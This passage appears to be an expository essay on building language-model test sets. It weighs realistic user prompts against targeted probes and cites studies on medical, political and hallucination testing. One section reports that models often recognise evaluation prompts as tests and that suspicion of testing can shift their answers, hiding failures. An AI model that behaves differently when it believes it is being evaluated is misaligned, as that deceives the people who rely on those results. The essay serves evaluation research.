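# Balancing realistic user prompts and targeted probes of known weaknesses in language model test sets

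## What a test set is for, and why the two aims conflict

A language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and writes a reply. Developers, researchers and regulators judge these models with test sets, which are fixed collections of prompts with a way of grading the replies. The grader, which may be a person or another model, decides whether each reply is a failure, and the share of replies that fail is the failure rate. The failure rate depends on both the model and the prompts in the set. Realistic prompts, which come from real use or closely imitate it, show how often the model fails its users. Targeted probes, which a tester picks because models tend to fail on them, show where it fails.

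OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) reports one result of each kind, and the two seem to conflict. The company wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions of each topic: neutral, mildly liberal, mildly conservative, emotionally charged liberal and emotionally charged conservative. In the neutral version on the US border, the user asks how the border affects security, humanitarian needs and the economy. In the charged conservative version, the user describes an invasion and demands to know why the country does not send in the military. Another model, GPT-5 thinking, scored the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1, following written instructions about five kinds of bias, such as when the tested model presents a political opinion as its own or covers only one side of a dispute.

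OpenAI's models stayed close to objective on neutral and mildly slanted prompts but showed what the company calls moderate bias on charged ones, with strongly charged liberal prompts producing the most. For context, the worst scores OpenAI gives for its older models, o3 and GPT-4o, are 0.138 and 0.107, and the rubric is so strict that even the reference answers the company wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero.

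OpenAI then applied the same grading method to a sample of production traffic, the conversations users have with a released model. It estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all responses showed any sign of political bias.

Both findings can be true. OpenAI attributes the low figure to users seldom asking politically slanted questions and to the model handling most of them well. If bias appears only in answers to political prompts, its overall rate is the share of prompts that are political multiplied by the share of political answers that are biased. Suppose one prompt in 200 is political. An overall rate of 0.01% is then compatible with bias in 2% of political answers, which is much less reassuring.

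The newsletter Free Systems, in *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, used Anthropic's data from April and May 2026 to estimate that politics made up about half a percent of US conversations with Claude, or roughly one in 200. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, found political content in 3.9% of 4.30 million public chatbot conversations, using a broad definition that includes complaints to government agencies and questions about benefits. If the share were 3.9%, OpenAI's figure of 0.01% would allow bias in only about one political answer in 390. Neither share describes ChatGPT's traffic as a whole, and Zu warns against treating the public collections as population estimates. OpenAI's figure is therefore consistent with quite different levels of bias in political conversations.

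Charged wording is even rarer. Most of the political messages in Zu's data ask for information, a draft or help with a document. Only a small minority state an opinion, and partisan framing is concentrated in those messages. OpenAI's charged prompts therefore resemble only a small share of political messages, which are themselves a small share of real use.

A tiny share can still be a large number of responses. Zu cites OpenAI's count of 18 billion ChatGPT messages a week in July 2025. At one response per message, 0.01% would be 1.8 million responses a week. That is an upper limit, and the true number may be far lower.

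### Prevalence, vulnerability and comparison

Prevalence is the share of responses in ordinary use that show a given failure. It depends on both the model and its users, so it can change while the model stays the same. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test set and 55.2% on another. By simple weighting, a user whose work is 90% the easier kind and 10% the harder would see it fail about 13% of the time, and a user with the opposite mix about 41%. Use also changes over time. Zu found that after the Associated Press called the 2024 US presidential election, political conversations in the United States became more opinionated and emotional, while comparable conversations elsewhere did not. A test of political bias in a quieter month would therefore have measured something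 slightly different.

A usable claim about prevalence therefore has to specify the users, the unit, the kind of failure and the uncertainty. In Zhao's invented example, a company should accept a customer-support model only if the 95% upper confidence bound on serious failures, per billing-dispute conversation, is below 2.5%. An upper confidence bound is, loosely, the highest failure rate that is still plausible given the test result. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates the bound for a run in which the grader finds no failures. With 520 prompts, it is 0.57%, or about one in 174. If the true rate were any higher, a run of 520 prompts would produce no failures less than one time in twenty.

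The bound covers only prompts like those in the test. Kaur points out that a model might fail only on prompts that are very rare in the test set but very common in use. In that case, a clean result would not limit how often the model fails in use. To apply the bound to deployment, the tester needs an argument that connects the test prompts to the prompts in use, and adding more prompts of the same kind does not provide one.

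Vulnerability is how readily a failure appears when someone chooses prompts to provoke it. One reproduced failure shows that the model can fail in that way, though Kaur notes that a clean run cannot rule the failure out. The degree of vulnerability found depends on how hard the tester tried to provoke the failure. In *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models* (2026), Lee, Zhang and colleagues had a language model repeatedly rewrite 500 ordinary prompts to make a target model hallucinate, meaning that it misread its source material or added claims the source did not support. In the main experiment, Mistral-7B both rewrote the prompts and answered them, and a different model graded the answers. In about three quarters of the runs, the worst answer fell in the most severe band. Lee and colleagues say plainly that their scores do not measure how often hallucination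 occurs in ordinary use.

A test set can also help a buyer choose the better of two models. For that purpose, the prompts need to separate the models, and the absolute failure rate matters less. Averages can hide most of the difference between models. When Lee and colleagues gave 200 of their rewritten prompts to five models, every model received a severe score on between 107 and 114 of them. But the prompts that drew severe scores differed from model to model. The rank correlations between models' scores ranged from about 0.04 to 0.19, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Models that look equal on average would therefore serve different groups of users quite differently.

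Comparing two models also takes more prompts than checking one. In Kaur's example, a model that fails on 1% of prompts has less than a 5% chance of getting through 299 prompts without a failure. A tester needs about 3,679 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that a second model fails half as often.

### Two meanings of "high-risk"

*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) treats how often a failure occurs in realistic use as the critical question for deployment, ahead of whether it can occur at all. That seems right for mistakes a user can ignore. It is less convincing where one mistake does lasting harm, and people usually bring up high-risk prompts in these cases.

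A prompt may be called high-risk because the model will probably fail on it, or because a failure would have serious consequences. The angry question about the border is high-risk in the first sense. A parent's question about how much paracetamol to give a feverish toddler is high-risk in the second, because a good model may get the dose right nearly every time but a rare wrong answer could seriously harm the child. It is clearer to reserve the term for prompts from categories where failure would have serious consequences, whether or not it is likely, and to call a prompt chosen because failure is likely a targeted probe.

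Finding likely failures and measuring harmful ones require different prompts. Someone looking for likely failures needs varied, sometimes tricky prompts, and learns a lot from the first failure that reproduces. Someone worried about harmful failures needs many plain prompts from the category where failures do the most harm, worded as parents would word them, to find out whether a low failure rate is low enough. A dozen trick questions about dosage would show that a determined person can make the model fail, but wouldn't measure the risk parents actually face. Published numbers are also hard to interpret when "high-risk" could refer to either kind of failure. A 10% failure rate on "high-risk prompts" is alarming if the prompts are ordinary medical questions, but nearly meaningless as a frequency if a tester selected them for being hard.

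### Why one set struggles to do both

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) is a paper from Forum AI, a company that turns the judgment of subject experts into automated graders. It describes "two goals in genuine tension" when building a test set. The first is for the prompts to mirror how real users write, with messy phrasing, unclear intent and uneven complexity, because a set of polished expert questions will miss important failures. The second is for the set to probe known weaknesses, fill a planned grid of topics and tasks, and include enough high-risk prompts for the findings to be statistically meaningful.

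The two aims conflict as much over how often a subject comes up as over how prompts are written. If OpenAI had drawn its 500 prompts at random from ordinary conversations, two or three would have concerned politics at the share Free Systems found, which was half a percent. At Zu's share, about 20 would have, most of them requests for information or help with a text. The set that OpenAI wrote by hand contains about 200 charged prompts, two for each topic. Finding even 200 political prompts of any kind by random draw, at half a percent, would require reading about 40,000 conversations.

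The handwritten set has the opposite gap, because its scores don't show how often users write prompts with each of the five slants. The designers included equal numbers of each so they could compare them. OpenAI had to use production traffic to find out how common each slant was. Most outside testers don't have such traffic, and every prompt takes time or money to write, run and grade, so adding prompts for one aim usually leaves fewer for the other.

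### The same dispute in software testing

Software engineers argued over this for decades before language models existed. John Musa of AT&T Bell Laboratories gave one side its main tool, the operational profile, which he set out in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (1993). An operational profile lists the things users do with a program and how often they do each. Testers spread their tests in the same proportions, so if a deadline cuts testing short, the most-used functions have at least had the most tests. Musa's later StickyMinds article for practitioners, *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, works through a call-forwarding service based on a real AT&T project. Testers had 500 test cases to hand out, and the operation that processed fax calls received 17% of them, or 85. The procedure for running the tests also made allowance for critical operations, so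 frequency was not the only factor.

Most testers instead looked for bugs. The weakness of this approach is that some bugs cause failures far more often than others. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the observed faults were of a kind that caused a failure, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years of operation. Removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

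*Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet, Littlewood and Strigini, 1998) used probability theory to compare "operational testing", which draws tests from expected use, with "debug testing", which aims at suspected defects. Earlier studies had mostly compared the methods by how likely they were to find a failure. Frankl and colleagues compared them by how often the program would still fail in use after programmers had fixed everything the tests exposed.

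Their model divides a program's failures into regions, each a set of inputs that one repair puts right. Let $q_i$ be the chance that an input in ordinary use falls in region $i$, and $d_i$ the chance that a debug test does. If every test comes from one fixed distribution, a region survives $T$ debug tests with probability $(1-d_i)^T$, and while it survives it adds $q_i$ to the failure probability. The expected failure probability after testing and repair is therefore

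$$\sum_i q_i(1-d_i)^T \quad\text{for debug testing,}\qquad \sum_i q_i(1-q_i)^T \quad\text{for operational testing.}$$

With a single region, debug testing is better exactly when $d$ is larger than $q$, meaning the tester's hunches are better than chance. With several regions, it matters which ones the tester finds. Frankl and colleagues describe a "debugger's nightmare" in which testers find and fix one failure after another, but all of them are so rare in use that the program hardly improves.

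In a small example, a program has one large failure region that ordinary use hits 1% of the time and five small ones that it hits 0.1% of the time each, so the program fails on 1.5% of inputs. The goal is to cut the failure rate to 1% or less with six tests, which means removing either the large region or all five small ones. The debug tester places one test in each of six areas of the program. In the three debug cases below, that tester has the same 1% chance of hitting the large region and a much better chance of hitting each small one.

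| Method | Chance of finding at least one failure | Chance of reaching the goal | Expected failure probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational testing | 8.7% | 5.8% | 1.44% |
| Debug, each small region found for certain | 100% | 100% | 0.99% |
| Debug, each small region found with 70% chance | 99.8% | 17.6% | 1.14% |
| Debug, each small region found with 50% chance | 96.9% | 4.1% | 1.24% |

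In the last row, the debug tester is almost sure to find something but is less likely to reach the goal than the operational tester, who will probably find nothing. This is because the operational tester gets six tries at the large region and the debug tester gets only one. The debug tester still does slightly better on expected failure probability, so which approach is better also depends on the measure used.

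Frankl and colleagues concluded that neither method is better in general. Debug testing delivers more reliability when testers have good intuition about where a program fails and which of those failures users will meet. Without both, operational testing, which draws its tests from expected use, may be the safer choice. Only debug testing has a real chance of finding very rare failures, but it cannot show that they are gone. Only operational testing gives a defensible estimate of the reliability achieved, and estimating extremely low failure rates this way would require an impossible number of tests.

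Frankl and colleagues use illustrative numbers and assume that every repair works perfectly and breaks nothing else. That assumption fits language models badly, since retraining a model to fix one kind of answer can change many others. The analysis also ranks failures only by frequency, which they acknowledge in a footnote, where they suggest running the comparison separately for each level of severity. Their conclusion therefore doesn't justify neglecting a rare but severe failure, such as a wrong answer about the toddler's dose.

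Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) later brought the argument to neural networks in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*. They objected that testers looking for adversarial examples, inputs that make a network go wrong, were likely to waste their budget on cases that hardly ever occur, and proposed searching for those users had a fair chance of meeting. For language models, Zhao compares the two kinds of testing to a driving lesson and a driving test. The instructor makes the learner repeat the manoeuvres that go badly, while the examiner follows a set protocol to decide whether the learner may drive. Benchmarks made of deliberately hard tasks are closer to the lesson, and scores on them are weak evidence of how a model will perform in ordinary use. But Zhao thinks one round of testing can serve both purposes if the tester samples failure-prone prompts more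 often than they occur in use, knows by how much, and corrects for it when estimating the failure rate.

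## Collecting prompts that resemble real use

A tester who adds extra failure-prone prompts can correct for them only if they know how often such prompts occur in ordinary use. The best evidence is a sample of what users wrote. Before collecting it, the tester has to decide which product, users, languages and months it should represent. Parents may ask both a pharmacy's chat assistant and ChatGPT about paracetamol for toddlers, but probably not equally often or in the same words, so a sample from one doesn't represent the other.

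### Sampling from logs

A company that runs a chatbot can sample its own logs. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI did this with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The researchers picked user messages at random, with every eligible message equally likely to be chosen. They kept the conversation up to and including the chosen message and deleted the rest. Software removed account identifiers and other identifying details. The model under test then wrote the next reply, and a grader checked it for failures. OpenAI mainly wanted to forecast failure rates before release, but the sampling steps suit any realistic test set.

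Sampling messages draws more heavily on long conversations than sampling conversations does. Suppose a log holds 90 conversations with one user message each and 10 conversations with ten. If the tester samples conversations, one in ten will be long. If the tester samples messages, more than half will come from long conversations, which contain 100 of the 190 messages. Prevalence is a share of responses, so testers should sample messages to measure it, but they should sample whole conversations to measure what share of conversations go wrong at some point.

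The earlier turns have to stay because the last message often means little alone. "And if she's already had some today?" is recognizable as a question about overdose only with the earlier messages. But an older model wrote the earlier replies, so the new model continues a conversation that might have gone differently if it had written them itself. Williams and colleagues traced their largest forecasting errors mostly to technical differences between the test environment and the live product, and much less to the old conversations.

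Sampling prompts over a long period evens out the effects of school holidays and news events, but prompts from a short, recent period are closer to what the next model will receive. Williams and colleagues chose long periods and later suspected that recent data would have been better. The rate of a typical kind of failure varied more from week to week under one model than between that model and its successor. They caution that OpenAI was also changing the model's standing instructions during those weeks, which could explain some of the variation.

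Even a random sample represents only the conversations eligible for it. OpenAI's sample included only users who let the company use their data to improve its models. It excluded Temporary Chats, which ChatGPT does not keep in a user's history, as well as employees' conversations, ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex (the company's coding agent), and the API, through which other firms build products on the model. It also excluded conversations with file attachments because the software could not process them.

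Each exclusion is reasonable, but together they remove many users with different needs. Excluding Enterprise and the API removes much of the model's use at work and inside other companies' products. The attachment filter removes, for example, parents who upload a medicine leaflet and tenants who upload a lease. People may well choose Temporary Chats, which are also excluded, for the subjects they least want on record, and some of those will be high-risk. The remaining sample is mostly text-only consumer chat from people who agreed to share it, and Williams and colleagues say that their estimates best represent this filtered sample.

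A larger sample does not correct the bias that filtering introduces. Suppose the filters remove 40% of traffic, and the model fails on 1% of the messages that remain but 3% of those removed. The failure rate across all traffic is 1.8%, but the estimate will approach 1% as the sample grows. The tester should therefore record every filter, the reason for it and the share of traffic it removes, and limit claims about how common failures are to the traffic that remains.

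Removing identifying data can change a prompt. If software strips a child's age and weight from a dosing question along with the name, the question becomes unanswerable, and a model that asks for the weight looks more careful than it would have in the real conversation, where the user had already given it. It is better to replace the name and either keep the details that determine the right answer or swap them for others that lead to the same answer.

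### Sources for builders without logs

The closest public substitutes for a company's logs are WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, each a collection of about a million chatbot conversations. Test set builders can also take questions from forums, recruit people to use a model, or have a second model act as the user.

| Source | What it tends to miss | How it ages |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Private subjects, long conversations, work with tools | Ends in May 2024 |
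| LMSYS-Chat-1M | People with a real task, as opposed to those trying out chatbots | Ends in 2023 |
| Forums and social media | Questions people won't ask in public, and people who never post | New posts keep arriving, but models may have trained on old ones |
| User studies | Real urgency, and people outside the recruitment pool | Tied to the models and habits of the time, and costly to repeat |
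| Simulated users | The variety of human behaviour | Easy to rerun, but changes with the model doing the simulating |

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, explain why WildChat has gaps. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024 to people who agreed to the release of their conversations, which gave users a good reason to ask sensitive questions elsewhere. In a random sample of about 100,000 conversations, 67% had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Long tasks involving tool use are largely absent. Sheahan and Carroll still found the collection informative about failure rates in ChatGPT, but much less so for failures involving tools.

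LMSYS-Chat-1M came mostly from a website where visitors tried out and compared chatbots. These visitors probably write more riddles and trick questions than people with a task to finish, which would make the collection a poor guide to how common any subject is in real use.

Forums offer fresher material in people's own words. Goldfarb and colleagues take political questions from forums and social media and edit them minimally. Medical researchers use r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified clinicians answer patients. But people write forum posts for strangers who may reply only once, so they have a reason to put the whole story in one message, while a chatbot user can start with half a sentence and add the rest later.

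User studies capture that behaviour directly. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 UK adults and gave each one or two of ten written medical scenarios. Participants had to decide what care to seek and name conditions that might explain the symptoms. Bean and colleagues randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group whose members could use whatever they normally would, usually a search engine or a trusted website.

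When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, a lower rate than the control group's. In these conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition only 66% to 73% of the time, partly because users had left out details. Performance dropped further when users failed to pick the right condition from those the model suggested. Using the scenario itself as a test prompt would miss both problems, and even a perfectly realistic prompt would catch only the first unless the tester also checked what people took from the answer.

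The participants read about an illness they did not have, and the scenarios covered only common conditions. The data are from 2024, so newer models might ask better questions. Bean and colleagues leave open whether that would help real users.

They also replaced the participants with simulated ones and ran 300 conversations. The simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real ones. They also varied too little: in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the ten simulated users either all chose the right level of care or all chose the wrong one. How often they named a relevant condition in a scenario was unrelated to how hard real people found it. Simulated users are useful for repeating a conversation many times under controlled conditions, but these results give little support for using them to estimate how well real people will do.

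### What cleaning up a prompt removes

People who prepare test sets tend to tidy the prompts by correcting the spelling, adding missing facts, dropping mistaken assumptions and merging several messages into one clear question. Each edit removes some of the work the model would have to do in real use.

In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) measured how much phrasing can affect a model's accuracy. They took 1,000 exam-style medical cases and had a model retell each one as a clinician, as a patient worried about money and work, and as a patient who talks about family and tradition and uses bodily metaphors. An automated check confirmed that the retellings kept the original facts. Twelve models, all small enough to download and run, answered 63.5% of the clinician versions correctly, compared with 54.6% and 53.1% of the two patient versions.

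In one case, the clinical version read "no hallucinations", and eight of eleven models chose the right diagnosis, a form of frontotemporal dementia. The patient's version read "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there", and eight of eleven chose Lewy body dementia, which is known for visual hallucinations.

When each model first rewrote the patient's account as a clinical note and then answered from the note, about half of the overall gap disappeared. An editor who turns patients' messages into clinical notes does that step for every model in the test. Tone alone may not explain the whole gap, because the patients' versions were more than twice as long as the clinical ones and Singh and colleagues generated them with different settings.

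Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) made smaller changes to patients' messages in *The Medium is the Message*. They added typos, extra spaces, hesitant wording or colourful language, or altered the patient's apparent gender, while keeping the clinical facts. The study used nine kinds of change and more than 6,700 scenarios, according to Medical Economics' *Even a small typo can throw off AI medical advice*. According to MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, the changes made the four models advise patients to manage at home 7% to 9% more often, and colourful language had the largest effect.

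A follow-up, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compared five models with ten physicians on whether a patient should stay at home, see someone in person, or get a test or referral. On the original messages, GPT-4o matched the physicians' majority verdict 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than the individual physicians did. Colourful language cut GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 percentage points.

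The rewording might have changed medically relevant information, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority verdict stayed the same. Averaged over all the changes of gender and tone, GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points and Qwen2.5-32B lost 13.0, while the physicians gained 0.8.

The two MIT studies found errors in opposite directions. In the first, altered messages made models more likely to recommend that patients stay at home, and in the second, they made models more likely to recommend unnecessary care. The studies used different sets of models and different reference answers, which may explain the difference. Either way, a tester can't account for messy wording by subtracting a fixed margin from a score on clean prompts.

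The effect also appears outside medicine. In *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite reading, common-sense and programming questions in the styles of 1,200 invented people. They also had it rewrite the questions in standard American English to separate the effect of style from the effect of rewriting. Most of the personal styles lowered scores, and some did so for all ten models tested.

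Newer models seem to handle patients' wording better, though the answer format can affect the results. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) revisited a study that reported ChatGPT Health recommending too little care in 51.6% of emergencies. They gave that study's 60 basic cases to six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The original prompts required a letter from A to D and did not allow clarifying questions.

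| Wording of the case | Form of answer | Acceptable advice |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the original restrictions | 81.8% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% |
| Patient-style | Letter | 84.4% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% |

Patient-style wording did not lower scores when the models answered with a letter. Scores were lower when they answered in free text, partly because of the grading. On the four clearest emergencies, the models recommended too little care in 17% of answers to the original prompts and 50% of free-text answers to patient-style ones. But in every one of those free-text failures, the model told the patient to be seen the same day, which the graders had to classify as "within 24–48 hours". Many answers also depended on what the patient would check or report back, and a one-message test cannot score what happens after that.

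In the same study, a model wrote the patient-style versions under instructions not to add or remove anything, but a physician found that 8 of the 60 had changed the content or the urgency. Fraile Navarro and colleagues replaced those 8 before the main test. Rewritten prompts need a similar check by someone who knows the subject.

Editors can also remove mistaken assumptions. Goldfarb and colleagues grade political answers partly on whether the model corrects a false premise without overcorrecting, which they can't do if an editor has already fixed the question. Editing can also make leading questions neutral. A participant in Bean and colleagues' study asked, "Could this be related to stress?" An editor might change that to "What could be causing this?", which invites a broader answer and is easier for the model to answer well.

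Merging messages also removes the difficulty of responding to an incomplete first message. Bean and colleagues read 30 of their conversations closely and found that 16 opened with only part of the necessary information. The user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16.

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split complete instructions into fragments and had a simulated user reveal at most one per turn. In one example, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and only later mentions how many snowballs he needs, how fast he makes them and how fast they melt. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average performance fell from 90% with the complete instruction to 65% with the fragments. Models tended to guess the missing facts, answer too early and then keep relying on their guesses.

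It is disputed how far this applies to real users. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) criticises the simulated users for failing to correct a model's wrong assumptions. Laban and colleagues think their simulation was, if anything, too easy on the models, because the user always supplied every detail in the end. Bean and colleagues' transcripts give some support to both views, since some people never gave the missing details and others corrected the model's mistakes. The fall of 25 points is good evidence that scattered information makes a task harder, but it is not an estimate of how much real users lose.

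The size of the fall also depends on training. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), training aimed at this weakness raised the accuracy of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, from 44.7% to 71.7% on fragmented instructions. Stronger models can also do worse as a conversation continues. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions and follow-ups, GPT-5's average score dropped from 75.2 out of 100 on the first question to 59.0 by the third.

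All this favours leaving prompts as users wrote them, with every turn in place, and editing only to protect privacy. If the grader needs a fact that the user left out, it can go in a note to the grader, where the model won't see it.

### Prompts that look like tests

Models can also often recognise polished prompts as tests. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of earlier sessions and asked it whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. The traditional tests included coding tasks, mathematics problems and scenarios designed to tempt a model into misbehaving. The comparison records came from real conversations and from a simulated deployment, in which GPT-5.2 answered messages sampled from its own logs. Williams and colleagues also searched the model's written reasoning for two signs of suspicion.

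| Measure | Traditional tests | Simulated deployment | Production conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, when asked, labels the session a test | 98.9–100% | At most about 14% | 5.38% |
| The reasoning discusses how someone may be checking the answer | 0.84–76.0% | At most about 0.3% | 0.12% |
| The reasoning mentions a test of the model's behaviour | 1.2–26.8% (behaviour tests only) | At most about 0.05% | 0.018% |

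The limits for simulated deployment come from Williams and colleagues' report that all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the production rates. The detector relied largely on obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

It is easier for a model to classify a session as a test or real use when asked than to notice a test unprompted. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) distinguishes these abilities and measures only classification when asked. It also cites an early example of unprompted noticing, in which Claude 3 Opus remarked during a retrieval task that a sentence might have been "inserted as a joke or to test if I was paying attention".

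An earlier benchmark that it describes used 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on tasks where the model acts through tools. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports scores above 0.7 on the same scale for simple classifiers that read the internal activity of six models. This shows that the models' internal activity differs between test prompts and real ones, though that could be partly because the prompts are formatted differently.

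Recognising test prompts distorts a result only if it changes the model's answers. Suppose a model fails on 2% of messages it classifies as real use and 0.5% of those it classifies as tests. If it correctly classifies 99% of the test prompts, the tester will measure a failure rate of about 0.5%. If it misclassifies only 5% of real messages as tests, users will see a failure rate of about 1.9%. The test could also overstate the failure rate, if the model refuses harmless requests that it classifies as tricks.

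The evidence that models can recognise tests is much stronger than the evidence on how much this changes their answers. Williams and colleagues, who used models to read the tested model's reasoning, did find that suspicion of being tested influenced its decisions more often in the behaviour tests than in simulated deployment. This is a particular worry for high-risk prompts, where a tester is often trying to detect a low failure rate and a small shift in behaviour could hide most of the failures.

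When a model uses tools, the files and tool outputs have to look real as well as the prompt's wording. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, using a second model to imitate the tools. A judge model then compared a real and an imitated continuation of the same session and tried to pick the real one. At first it chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, close to chance, once the imitating model had the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool outputs and read-only access to network services.

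A builder can run the same kind of detector on a new test set to find prompts that look like tests. Removing every flagged prompt would be a mistake, though. The real conversations that GPT-5.2 labelled as tests came largely from people trying out the chatbot or asking for help with schoolwork, and a realistic set needs some of those too.

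## Writing prompts that target known weaknesses

A random sample of real conversations usually contains too few examples of any one weakness for testers to study it or tell whether a fix has worked. Testers can get more examples by collecting conversations that went wrong, asking subject experts to write hard cases, editing a harmless prompt until the model fails, or writing pairs of prompts that differ in one respect.

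### Failures from production

A conversation that has already gone wrong makes a good probe because a real user wrote the prompt and a model failed on it. For *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, Lee and Kahng (2026) interviewed five people who build products on language models, including banking chatbots and tools that turn questions into database queries. Their teams could not foresee everything users would type. One interviewee recalled that after release "we kept getting 'this doesn't work' cases". Teams usually responded to a new failure by changing the model's standing instructions, trying a few examples and waiting for the next failure.

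Lee and Kahng built a tool that turns each failure into several tests. The user marks a bad answer and writes a short reason, and the tool generates a few similar prompts for the user to judge. The 16 people in their study built larger test sets and wrote more specific instructions with this tool than with a baseline tool.

Similar prompts test whether a fix generalizes beyond the prompt that exposed the weakness. Suppose a chatbot gives a parent a paracetamol dose in millilitres without asking the strength of the syrup. Retesting the same message shows only whether the developer has fixed that case. Versions with other ages, products and wordings show whether the model now asks about strength in general. A version in which the parent has already stated the strength shows whether the model has started asking needlessly.

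OpenAI does this on a larger scale. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the Production Benchmarks, a set of conversations modelled on challenging examples from production. OpenAI's existing models had come to score too well on its older tests, so the company built this set around cases they did not yet handle ideally. A grader checks whether each reply contains material that OpenAI's policies forbid. The scores below, for two successive models, come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026).

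| Category | GPT-5.3 Instant, replies within policy | GPT-5.5 Instant, replies within policy | Statistically significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent illicit behaviour | 92.7% | 95.7% | No |
| Self-harm | 88.4% | 87.8% | No |
| Hate and harassment | 90.4% | 82.7% | No |
| Sexual content | 85.7% | 80.6% | Yes |
| Gore | 86.7% | 70.3% | Yes |

The fall of 5.1 points for sexual content is statistically significant, but the larger fall of 7.7 points for hate is not. OpenAI used a McNemar test, which counts only the conversations on which one model passed and the other failed. For example, the new model might fail 20 conversations that the old one passed and pass 8 that the old one failed. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 3.6% of the time. The same net loss of 12 would be weaker evidence if the models had disagreed on 100 conversations.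 A smaller fall can therefore be stronger evidence of a real decline if the category contains more conversations or the disagreements are more one-sided.

OpenAI warns that error rates on these benchmarks "are not representative of average production traffic". It also graded GPT-5.4 Thinking's replies to messages sampled from ordinary traffic, and estimated that 99.9534% would comply with its harassment policy, or about one violation in 2,100 replies. On the difficult hate and harassment conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant broke the policy about one time in six. That rate is several hundred times higher, but the comparison is rough because the figures concern different models and slightly different categories.

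To test factual accuracy, OpenAI uses conversations in which users of earlier models flagged an error, along with fact-heavy conversations and difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. User reports also leave a gap, because users can flag only the errors they notice. A parent who has to ask what dose of a medicine to give often can't tell that the answer is wrong, so a test set built from complaints probably contains too few mistakes of this kind.

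### Edge cases written by hand

Someone has to write the cases that users have not tried yet, or that are too rare or too private to turn up in complaints. The practitioners Lee and Kahng interviewed wrote tests for off-topic requests and for subjects a client had forbidden, such as mentions of a competitor. Some hired outside firms when they lacked the expertise. However, experts may focus on problems their field already discusses. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) consider that focus acceptable for diagnosing a specific fault but unsuitable for a broad test of ability.

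Hand-written probes can be easy for people. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) started with social media posts about elementary mistakes by new models, then wrote new questions that each test a single skill. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count the ones at the front that have no steam rising from them.

A question qualified only if it was easy to explain, easy to answer without special knowledge, and absurd for a leading model to get wrong. At least one of five models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, also had to get it wrong at least once in four tries. The final set has 544 prompts in families of four close variants, with each family based on one qualifying question.

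Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, and all five reached 100% when one success in four tries was enough. Their average fell to 85.8%, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%, when a model had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. Across all 18 models, the gap between the lenient and strict measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Questions about images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with those than with text.

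Part of the drop comes from the stricter rule alone. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time, though its single-try score makes it look nearly finished. Still, the strict measure better reflects what matters to someone who gives a model the same routine job every day and does not check each result.

### Editing a harmless prompt until the model fails

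Writers are slow, and a model may have faults that no writer would guess. Lee and colleagues automated the search when they built their hallucination tests. Each of their starting prompts came with a source passage from which the model was supposed to answer, and went through the following loop:

1. The target model answers the prompt.
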